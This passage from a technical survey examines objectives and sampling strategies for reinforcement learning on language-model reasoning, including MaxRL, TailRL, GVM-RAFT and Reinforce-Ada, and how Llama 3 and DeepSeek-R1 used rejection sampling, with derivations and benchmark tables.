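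Tajwar and colleagues cite other work, including *ProRL* (2025), in which reinforcement learning raised pass@k on reasoning tasks, so the loss is not inevitable. The outcome probably depends on the training problems as well as the objective.

### Mislabelled and unsolvable prompts

Some prompts have low pass rates because their answer key is wrong. The verifier then rejects correct outputs and accepts only those that give the same wrong answer as the key. Dividing by the pass rate gives these rare matches more weight.

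Suppose 950 of 1,000 prompts have correct answer keys and a pass rate of 0.6, and the other 50 have wrong keys that the model matches 2% of the time. With 16 samples per prompt, the mislabelled prompts supply about 16 of roughly 9,100 accepted samples, or 0.2%. If each prompt with at least one success counts equally, they make up 1.4% of the training weight, about eight times as much. Sampling every prompt until it succeeds would raise their share to 5%. Limiting the number of samples gives some protection because most mislabelled prompts produce no accepted output and so don't affect training. Drawing more samples brings MaxRL closer to maximum likelihood but weakens this protection.

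MaxRL skips any prompt without a success, so unsolvable prompts are harmless if the verifier never makes a mistake. With an imperfect verifier, any accepted output for an unsolvable prompt is a false success. If one of 16 outputs passes by mistake, then before subtracting the baseline, MaxRL gives that prompt as much weight as one with 16 correct outputs. Training on expected reward would give it one-sixteenth of that weight.

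A developer could reduce the risk by checking the answer keys of prompts that the model rarely solves, or by limiting each prompt's weight. A limit would also reduce the weight of hard prompts with correct keys, which are the ones MaxRL is meant to emphasize.

### Whether the logarithm is the right choice

Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective because supervised learning uses it when each input has a correct label. Davis and Recht doubt that this argument applies to reasoning problems. A reasoning problem can have many correct outputs, so the log pass rate is not the likelihood of any particular observed output. They see no reason to prefer any other function of the pass rate over the pass rate itself. If a model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, all increasing functions of the pass rate have the same optimum, with every pass rate at 1. Davis and Recht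 compare the choice of function to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

Objectives with the same optimum can still differ in how easy they are to train on. In the ImageNet experiment, supervised training and REINFORCE both had their optimum at a probability of 1 on the correct label, but only supervised training made much progress. The choice of function also matters when a model cannot solve every prompt and has to do worse on some to do better on others, as in the yes-and-no example.

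Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, treats the strength of the weighting as an adjustable number $\gamma$, with

$$w(p) = p^{-\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives expected reward, setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values give hard prompts even more weight. Like MaxRL, the method uses a version of this weight that can be estimated without bias from a finite number of samples. It averages the gradients of a prompt's correct outputs and multiplies the average by a factor that depends on the number of correct outputs. With one correct output in 16 samples, the factor is 0.06 for $\gamma=0$, 0.28 for $\gamma=0.5$, 1 for $\gamma=1$ and 8.5 for $\gamma=2$. When all 16 are correct, the factor is 1 for every $\gamma$.

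Large factors also amplify noise, because an average over one correct output is much less reliable than an average over 16. Zheng shows that both components of the estimate's variance grow with the square of the factor. This is a reason to be cautious about values of $\gamma$ above 1.

Zheng also argues that objectives should be compared using steps of equal length, since a larger weight can look better simply because it moves the parameters further. If steps are equally long and the gradients of different prompts are treated as independent, the best weights for one small step depend on the measure of success. For the prompts with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, each with one log-odds parameter, a small step along the maximum-likelihood gradient raises the average pass rate by only 78% as much as an equally long step along the expected-reward gradient, which is the direction in which the average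 pass rate rises fastest.

Any improvement in pass@1 from using the logarithm must therefore come from later steps, once prompts that were too hard at the start have become easier. MaxRL's slow start and higher final score on GSM8K fit this explanation. Zheng's criterion covers only the next step, so it cannot be used to determine which objective is better after thousands of steps. *RL2ML* supports its proposal with theory and illustrative curves instead of training runs.

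### Graded rewards

MaxRL needs binary rewards, but many tasks have better and worse successes. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold $\tau$ as a separate test that an output passes if its reward is above $\tau$. The expected reward is the average chance of passing over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, maximizes the average logarithm of this chance:

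$$\int_0^1 \log P\big(r(x,y) > \tau\big)\, d\tau.$$

The earlier method ReST raised its reward threshold in stages, whereas TailRL uses all thresholds at once and gives more weight to those the model rarely passes. With a binary reward, every threshold is the same test, so the objective reduces to MaxRL's.

The estimator divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that pass it. In the earlier three-output example, ten samples might consist of seven of A (reward 0.2), two of B (0.5) and one of C (1.0). All ten pass the thresholds below 0.2, so each receives 0.2/10, or 0.02. The two B samples and C also pass the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, so each receives another 0.3/3, or 0.10. Only C passes the thresholds from 0.5 to 1, so it receives another 0.50. The final weights are 0.02 for each A, 0.12 for each B and 0.62 for C.

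The table compares one exact round of EM for this objective with a round that uses the reward itself as the weight.

| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Reward as the weight | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| TailRL | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The gradient is again a sum over numbers of attempts, but it uses the expected reward of the best of $k$ samples instead of pass@k. In practice, TailRL subtracts the group's average weight from each sample's weight. Adding a constant to every reward, and extending the thresholds to match, then has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every sample's weight and the subtraction removes it. Other changes to the reward scale still matter. For example, stretching the top of the scale gives the best outputs more weight, so developers have to choose how to convert quality into a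 number.

TailRL is also more sensitive to a false high score. If the verifier mistakenly gives one of the seven As a reward of 1.0, that sample's share of the total weight rises from 2% to 34%. If the weight were the reward itself, the share would rise from 6% to 24%. A learned reward model that occasionally overrates an output could therefore do more damage under TailRL.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that TailRL learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. In a task of locating items on a computer screen, it matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 128 to 256 times fewer samples. When the task was to make programs faster, the best of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times as fast as the input program, while GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input. A user could obtain that speedup in practice by running the sampled programs to find the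 fastest one. On the screen task, a user who doesn't already know the right location would need another way to choose among the samples.

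## GVM-RAFT: how many samples to draw for each prompt

MaxRL and TailRL change how much each sample counts, but they draw the same number of samples for every prompt. If all of a hard prompt's samples fail, there is no successful sample to give more weight to. A developer can address this by drawing more samples for hard prompts and fewer for easy ones. Yao and colleagues used the EM derivation to work out how many samples each prompt should get to minimize the variance of the gradient. Their method, GVM-RAFT, adds this way of allocating samples to an existing algorithm called RAFT.

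### Equal budgets in RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning as a simpler alternative to PPO:

1. Take a batch of prompts and draw $K$ outputs for each from the current model.
2. Score the outputs with a reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept outputs, and repeat until the reward stops rising.

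PPO typically holds four models in memory at once, while RAFT can run its steps separately and load one model at a time. Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, using a reward model that matched human preferences on 75% of validation pairs.

With a learned reward model, every prompt contributes one output. With an answer checker, the best of $K$ outputs may still be wrong, so later versions keep every correct output and leave out prompts that have none. Drawing the same number of samples for every prompt then produces more data for easy prompts than for hard ones. Eight samples yield an average of 7.2 correct outputs for an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 but only 0.8 for a hard prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, and there is a 43% chance that none of the hard prompt's eight samples is correct. When the hard prompt contributes, its gradient usually comes from one or two outputs and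 would change considerably if the developer sampled again. Dividing by the number of correct outputs gives the two prompts equal weight but does not make the hard prompt's gradient less noisy.

### The allocation with the least variance

Suppose prompt $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ samples. To estimate its EM gradient, add up $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_i)$ over the correct samples and divide by $n_i p_i$. Each draw therefore contributes its gradient divided by $p_i$ with probability $p_i$, and zero otherwise. If $G_i^2$ is the average squared length of the gradient over correct outputs, the average squared contribution is $p_i \times G_i^2/p_i^2 = G_i^2/p_i$. Averaging $n_i$ independent draws gives

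$$\text{variance for prompt } i \;\leq\; \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of successes. (This is an upper bound because it leaves out the squared length of the mean gradient, which would be subtracted.)

With $N$ samples in total, the best allocation minimizes the sum of these bounds. At the minimum, moving one sample from any prompt to another must bring no gain, so the derivative $G_i^2/(p_i n_i^2)$ has to be the same for every prompt. Solving for $n_i$ gives

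$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

This agrees with the proposition that Yao and colleagues prove, once its regularization is set to zero.

If two prompts have equal gradient norms and pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the harder one should get three times as many samples. The table compares this split with two other ways to divide 16 samples, with $G_i = 1$ for both prompts.

| Allocation | Draws (easy, hard) | Expected successes | Variance bound |
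|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draws | 8, 8 | 7.2, 0.8 | 1.39 |
| $n_i \propto 1/\sqrt{p_i}$ | 4, 12 | 3.6, 1.2 | 1.11 |
| $n_i \propto 1/p_i$ (equal successes) | 1.6, 14.4 | 1.44, 1.44 | 1.39 |

Equal draws would need 20 samples to match the bound that the square-root rule reaches with 16. Aiming for equal successes is no better than equal draws, because it gives the easy prompt too few samples. When gradient norms are equal, equal draws and equal successes have the same bound for any pass rates.

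The saving is larger when a few prompts are much harder than the rest. If 90% of prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and 10% have a pass rate of 0.01, drawing the same number of samples for every prompt takes 2.9 times as many samples in total.

### Cutting off nearly hopeless prompts

Without a limit, the rule would spend most of the budget on prompts that the model almost never solves. Some of these are beyond the model's ability, and others have a wrong answer key. Yao and colleagues therefore multiply each prompt's variance by $1/(1+\alpha/p_i^\beta)$, which is close to 1 for most prompts and approaches zero as the pass rate does. The allocation becomes

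$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\beta-1}}}.$$

They set $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 2$. The table shows the resulting weights for equal gradient norms.

| Pass rate | Without regularization | With regularization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.03 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 1.0 |

The weight peaks at a pass rate of about 3% and falls as the pass rate approaches zero. This fall does not remove every mislabelled prompt. If the model matches a wrong answer key 2% of the time, the prompt's weight is 3.8, close to the maximum.

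### Estimating the pass rates first

The formula needs pass rates and gradient norms that nobody knows in advance, so the practical algorithm spends some samples on measuring them:

1. Draw $N'$ trial samples for each prompt from the current model.
2. Estimate the pass rate as the share of correct samples, and the gradient norm as the average over those correct samples.
3. Compute each prompt's budget from the formula.
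4. Draw the budgeted number of new samples and keep the correct ones.
5. Train on them for about ten updates, then return to step 1.

Yao and colleagues measure the gradient in only one layer to save computation. The budgets were similar whether they used the model's input layer or its output layer. Prompts with low pass rates tended to have larger gradients, so including the gradient norm usually shifts the budget further towards hard prompts. One iteration with eight trial samples and an average of eight training samples per prompt took about 90 minutes on four H100 processors.

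If all the trial samples fail, the estimated pass rate is zero and the prompt gets no budget. With eight trial samples, this happens to 43% of prompts with a pass rate of 0.1 and 92% of those with a pass rate of 0.01. With 32, it happens to 3% and 72%. The smallest non-zero estimate from eight samples is 0.125, where the regularization changes the weight by only 3%, so whether a prompt is cut off depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds at least once in eight attempts.

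### When the loss is certain to fall

Yao and colleagues also prove a convergence result. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the negative average log pass rate and $\eta$ the learning rate. They assume that the log-probability is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $1/\gamma$ times the distance the parameters move. If $\eta \leq \gamma$, the expected change in the loss over the whole of training satisfies

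$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{end}})] - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)] \;\leq\; -\frac{\eta}{2}\,\Delta + \frac{\eta^2}{2\gamma}\,\Omega,$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the squared lengths of the true M-step gradients at every update and $\Omega$ adds up the variances of their estimates. The loss is certain to fall if $\Omega$ is less than $\gamma/\eta$ times $\Delta$. As training nears an optimum, the true gradients shrink but the sampling noise may not, so the developer needs more samples or a lower learning rate.

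The theorem applies to any allocation with a low enough variance, and GVM is one way to lower the variance. A second theorem gives a faster decrease but requires the loss to be convex, which a neural network's loss is not. Both theorems use an average over each prompt's correct samples, so they assume that every prompt has at least one. The practical algorithm violates this assumption when it cuts prompts off.

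### Results on Qwen models

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained on problems from the Numina-Math collection. GVM was added to GRPO and to RAFT++, the version of RAFT with importance weights and clipping that nearly matched GRPO in the earlier comparison. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five tests: Math500, Minerva Math, Olympiad Bench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
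|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| RAFT++ | 36.4 | 49.1 |
| GVM-RAFT++ | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| GRPO | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| GVM-GRPO | 40.4 | 49.9 |

GVM raised the small model's average by 3.2 points with RAFT++ and 2.3 with GRPO. Almost half of the gain with RAFT++ came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. On the larger model, GVM made little difference to final accuracy.

Yao and colleagues also report that GVM-RAFT++ learned about twice as fast as RAFT++ with 8 samples per prompt, and about four times as fast with 32. They measure speed in update steps, which leaves out the computation used for estimation. In both settings, the trial stage draws as many samples as the training stage, so counting all generated samples would halve the speedup to roughly 1x with 8 samples per prompt and 2x with 32, before including the time to compute gradient norms. They do not give a matching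 running time for plain RAFT++.

GVM-RAFT++ also had a higher clipping limit than the RAFT++ baseline. RAFT++ could raise a token's probability by up to 28% before clipping took effect, while the limit for GVM-RAFT++ was 40% and later 35%. A higher limit had already helped RAFT++ in other experiments, so some of the improvement may come from the limit rather than from GVM.

With GRPO, the new sample budgets change the training objective as well as the gradient variance. The implementation splits each prompt's samples into groups of four and treats each group as a separate copy of the prompt, so a prompt with 12 samples counts three times as much as one with 4. This extra weight on hard prompts could improve results even if the variance stayed the same.

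### How the objective changes the allocation

Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, put both effects in one framework. Like Davis and Recht, they maximize the average of an increasing function of the pass rate $p$, which gives each prompt a weight. A developer can apply this weight by multiplying the gradient by it, by drawing proportionally more samples and counting them all equally, or by doing some of both. For the log pass rate, the weight is $1/p$, and the method splits it evenly by scaling both the number of samples and the gradient by $1/\sqrt{p}$.

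The GVM-RAFT paper also extends the variance calculation to REINFORCE with a baseline. If gradient norms are equal, the best allocation depends on the objective and on whether there is a baseline. The table shows 16 samples divided between the same two prompts.

| Objective | Baseline | $n_i$ proportional to | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log pass rate | no | $1/\sqrt{p}$ | 4 | 12 |
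| Average log pass rate | yes | $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| Average pass rate | no | $\sqrt{p}$ | 12 | 4 |
| Average pass rate | yes | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 8 | 8 |

When the objective is the average pass rate and there is no baseline, the easy prompt should get more samples because it contributes most of the noise. With a baseline, prompts with pass rates near 0.5 should get the most. GVM's preference for hard prompts therefore comes from maximizing the log pass rate. Variance alone gives a developer who wants the highest average pass rate no reason to adopt this preference.

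### Adapting without a trial stage

Xiong and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the GVM-RAFT paper, criticize its trial stage for discarding the hard prompts that most need samples. One of their alternatives, Reinforce-Ada-Est, keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate from earlier training and combines it with a prior so that the estimate never reaches zero. For example, a prior worth one success and one failure turns 0 successes in 8 into an estimate of 0.1. Another, Reinforce-Ada-Seq-balance, keeps sampling a prompt until it has enough correct and incorrect outputs or reaches 32 samples, then trains on four of those samples.

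The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four mathematics test sets, weighted by their size, along with the time per update.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 samples | 45.3 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 46.1 | – |
| GRPO, 16 samples | 47.3 | – |
| Reinforce-Ada-Est | 46.5 | 1.3 |
| Reinforce-Ada-Seq-balance | 47.6 | 2.8 |

Reinforce-Ada-Est beat GRPO with 8 samples per prompt by 0.4 points while drawing about as many samples, which is the closest comparison at an equal number of samples. Sequential sampling did slightly better than GRPO with 16 samples while drawing fewer, but each update took 2.8 times as long as for GRPO with 4. On a training set of hard prompts, sequential sampling's lead over GRPO with 4 samples grew from 2.3 to 3.6 points, as expected if the benefit comes from finding rare successes.

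In *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who are outside this group, object to the computation that gradient norms require. They allocate samples in proportion to an estimate of $p(1-p)$, using only past success counts. Their derivation calls for the square root of this quantity, so their practical rule favours prompts with middling pass rates more strongly than their theory does. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their method's average pass@1 over six tests was 32.7%, compared with 29.0% for GRPO, but the method also changes how much each token counts. Neither this comparison nor the one for Reinforce-Ada includes GVM-RAFT, so neither tests its reported speedup.

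Other methods predict the gradient variance or measure the sampling budget differently. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's gradient variance from past results and from the results of similar prompts. *DUET* (2026) sets the budget in tokens, since a long output takes more compute to generate than a short one. The allocation that minimizes variance under that budget makes each prompt's number of samples inversely proportional to the square root of its average output length. At equal variance per sample, a prompt whose outputs are four times as long should get half as many samples.

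Researchers still disagree about how to handle prompts with no early successes. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) stops sampling a prompt once its outputs look likely to be all correct or all incorrect, whereas Reinforce-Ada's sequential version continues up to its limit. After only a few failures, it is often impossible to tell which approach is right for a given prompt, because a prompt the model could learn from can produce the same early results as one it cannot solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* keeps a fixed budget because adaptive sampling is more complex to implement, while STaR reveals the answer to the model instead of drawing more samples.

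## Rejection sampling in the training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one kind of problem with one verifier. Developers of released models use rejection sampling as one of several training stages and mix the accepted samples with other data. Their technical reports describe these stages in some detail but give little evidence of how much each one helped.

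### Llama 3: the best of 10 to 30 samples

Meta had already used rejection sampling in *Llama 2* (2023), where only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, produced samples. Smaller models trained on the large model's outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a longer procedure, now mainly of historical interest, for a model with 405 billion parameters:

1. Collect human preferences between pairs of outputs, and train a reward model on all the preferences gathered so far.
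2. Draw 10 to 30 outputs for each prompt from the latest chat model, and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Fine-tune the pre-trained model on the kept outputs, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.
4. Apply Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.
5. Repeat with the new model as the sampler.

Meta ran six rounds of post-training on Llama 3. It usually sampled answers from the best model of the previous round, but for coding prompts it used a separate code expert trained on another trillion tokens, mostly code. In later rounds, Meta added instructions to the sampling prompts to control tone and formatting. For languages other than English, it first chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1, then settled on 0.6 because high temperatures sometimes made the model switch languages mid-answer.

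For mathematics, Meta used a procedure closer to ReST-EM, sampling several solutions per problem and keeping those with the correct answer. It also trained reward models to detect faulty intermediate steps, which checking only the final answer would miss.

Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own unfiltered code did not help and could make it worse, so Meta added syntax checks and unit tests. Meta also tried keeping only code responses that earlier versions of Llama 3 had judged perfect for both correctness and style. At first this lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. For tool use, such as calling a search engine, rejection sampling brought no gain, so Meta left it out.

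### When best-of-K is an exact E-step

Keeping the best output differs from weighting each output by its reward, but it does fit EM under another definition of success. Let $u(y)$ be the share of the sampler's outputs for a prompt that score below $y$, and suppose there are no ties. Output $y$ beats $K-1$ other samples with probability $u(y)^{K-1}$. If this counts as success, the reward-weighted distribution is

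$$q^*(y) = K\,p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,u(y)^{K-1},$$

which is exactly the distribution of the best of $K$ samples. The factor $K$ appears because each of the $K$ samples is equally likely to be the best, so the probability of success is $1/K$.

This probability is the same for every prompt, so easy and hard prompts count equally. The selection also strongly favors high-scoring outputs. With $K=10$, an output that scores higher than 99% of the others becomes 9 times as likely, while a median output becomes about 50 times less likely. With $K=30$, the high-scoring output becomes 22 times as likely, and the median output is almost never selected.

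After one exact round of EM, a sample from the new model has a greater than $1/K$ chance of beating $K-1$ samples from the old one. This guarantee doesn't extend across Meta's six rounds, because each round changes both the reward model and the model whose samples must be beaten. It also assumes that the samples come from the model EM is meant to improve, which was not the case when the code expert produced them.

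### DeepSeek-R1: 600,000 filtered solutions

DeepSeek used rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The result is Dev1.
2. Train Dev1 with GRPO, with an added reward for reasoning in a single language. The result is Dev2.
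3. Sample several solutions per prompt from this model and keep the correct, readable ones.
4. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base again, on these solutions and other data. The result is Dev3.
5. Train Dev3 with reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general tasks to produce DeepSeek-R1.

The examples in step 1 also began as filtered samples, from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Human annotators and another model then rewrote them in a more conversational style, so they no longer followed any model's reward-weighted distribution.

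In step 3, the verifier was either a fixed rule or DeepSeek-V3, which compared each solution with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 other examples, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The table shows the final dataset by subject.

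| Subject | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

General examples make up 22% of the dataset but only 6% of its tokens. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU hours used for the whole project, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

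The readability filters are compatible with EM if success means passing every check. EM's guarantee then covers the chance that an output is both correct and readable, so accuracy alone could fall. The filters can also change each prompt's share of the accepted samples. Suppose they accept 80% of the correct solutions to an easy problem but 20% of those to a hard one, whose solutions tend to have longer paragraphs. Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 then become 0.72 and 0.02, so the easy problem has 36 times as many accepted samples as the hard one, up from 9 times. DeepSeek does not report such an effect, but Meta's strict code filter had a similar one.

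### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table shows scores at each stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model rates the tested model's answers above a reference model's.

| Test | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
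| MATH (500 problems) | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev3 started from the base model, so fine-tuning on samples was enough to reproduce the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning had given Dev2. It is less clear whether fine-tuning improved on that ability, since the gain on AIME amounts to about one more problem out of 30 and the score on MATH fell slightly. The largest gain was on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek attributes this gain and the one on AlpacaEval to the general and software-engineering data. Dev3 scored lower than Dev2 on some tests of knowledge, falling from 91.9 to 86.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. These scores measure the effect of the whole dataset, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of the filtered samples.

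### Smaller models trained on the same data

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning afterward. DeepSeek describes the examples as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but according to the paper's appendix, the reasoning data came from the checkpoint from the first reinforcement-learning stage. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

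| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concludes that small models gain more from distillation than from their own reinforcement learning, which may require far more computation. Singh and colleagues likewise found that samples from a larger model worked better than a small model's own. But DeepSeek's fine-tuned model learned from a model about 20 times its size, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning is a better algorithm than reinforcement learning. A fair test would give both methods samples from the same model, as in the comparisons of RAFT and GRPO.

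### How both pipelines depart from EM

| | Exact EM | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Current model | Best model from the previous round, or a specialist | Model from the first reinforcement-learning stage |
| Selection | Weight by chance of success | Highest reward out of 10–30 | All correct, readable outputs |
| Other training data | None | Synthetic and human-curated | About 200,000 examples |
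| Fine-tuning starts from | Any model, if the bound does not fall | Pre-trained model | Pre-trained model |
| Rounds | Repeated | Six, each followed by DPO | One main round, between reinforcement-learning stages |

ReST-EM also restarts from the pre-trained model, and a good enough M-step can start from any weights. Adding other data is a larger departure from EM, because fine-tuning then maximizes the likelihood of the whole mixture, which can rise while the likelihood of the accepted samples falls. The EM theorem therefore does not guarantee that either model improved. In DeepSeek-R1, the gains in reasoning before the sampling stage came from GRPO, so a single round of sampling and fine-tuning mainly had to preserve them in a model that could also do other tasks.

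Neither Meta nor DeepSeek invokes EM when describing these stages, so calling either pipeline EM is an interpretation. Meta cites a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues as precedent for choosing the best of several samples. DeepSeek gives practical reasons. The output of its first model, trained only with reinforcement learning, mixed languages and was hard to read, and reliable rewards are difficult to define for tasks such as creative writing. DeepSeek also suggests rejection sampling for future software-engineering training, because slow tests make online reinforcement learning inefficient.

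### Technical reports from 2026

According to some reports from 2026, developers still use rejection sampling. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model for coding and agent tasks, describes using it to produce solutions to logic problems that a program can check. The developers also used it, along with expert models trained by reinforcement learning, to improve the fine-tuning data for coding and agents. For mathematics and science, they kept only problems that were challenging for their previous model, GLM-4.7.

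*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that processes images and text for agents in the physical world. Its training closely follows that of DeepSeek-R1. The developers draw four samples per prompt from a model trained with reinforcement learning and accept answers whose reward reaches a threshold set for each task. They then retrain the pre-trained checkpoint on these answers and use the result to start a second stage of reinforcement learning. They do this because they consider reinforcement learning a resource-intensive way to scale up reasoning. With only four samples, however, many hard prompts will yield no accepted answers.

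DeepSeek has since changed its recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) fine-tunes a separate specialist for each domain, trains it further with GRPO, and combines the specialists through on-policy distillation. The combined model generates outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. This minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$, whereas fine-tuning on a teacher's samples minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$. On-policy distillation therefore penalizes the model more for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher than for missing some of the teacher's solutions.

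In DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuning on filtered samples combined reasoning with general abilities in one model. On-policy distillation seems to have taken over this role in DeepSeek-V4. It is unclear whether rejection sampling is still used elsewhere in the pipeline, because the overview describes the specialists' initial fine-tuning data only as high-quality and domain-specific. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also combines fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. It attributes nearly all of the model's gains to better data and training environments and mentions "rigorous filtering", which could mean discarding failed outputs, removing unsuitable tasks, or both.

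Slinko and colleagues call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for models that act as agents. This general statement suggests that the method is widely used, but it doesn't show how any particular released model was made.

### Experiments that isolate the stage

To measure what rejection sampling contributes, a developer has to train the same model without it, changing nothing else. Reports on large models rarely include this comparison.

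*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tests the filter directly by fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a predecessor of GLM-5, on 1,181 agent runs with and without rejection sampling. The average score across five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. The filter prevented serious damage, but the evidence that self-training improved the model is much weaker. The score rose from 0.062 to 0.169 on one benchmark, while the average on the other four fell by 0.006.

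*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) removes the whole rejection-sampling fine-tuning stage instead of just the filter. The full pipeline has an initial training stage, then rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then DPO. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Initial stage | DPO only | Rejection sampling, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
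| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.0 | 78.8 | 79.6 |

Leaving out rejection sampling lowered the smaller model's score by 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.9). DPO had only 7% fewer training pairs without it, which is unlikely to explain the drop. The larger model's score fell by 0.8 points (interval 0.1 to 1.5, not corrected for testing several hypotheses). The full pipeline includes an extra round of fine-tuning, so some of the benefit may come from more training rather than the choice of samples. The larger model also started with a much higher score and belongs to a newer generation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.
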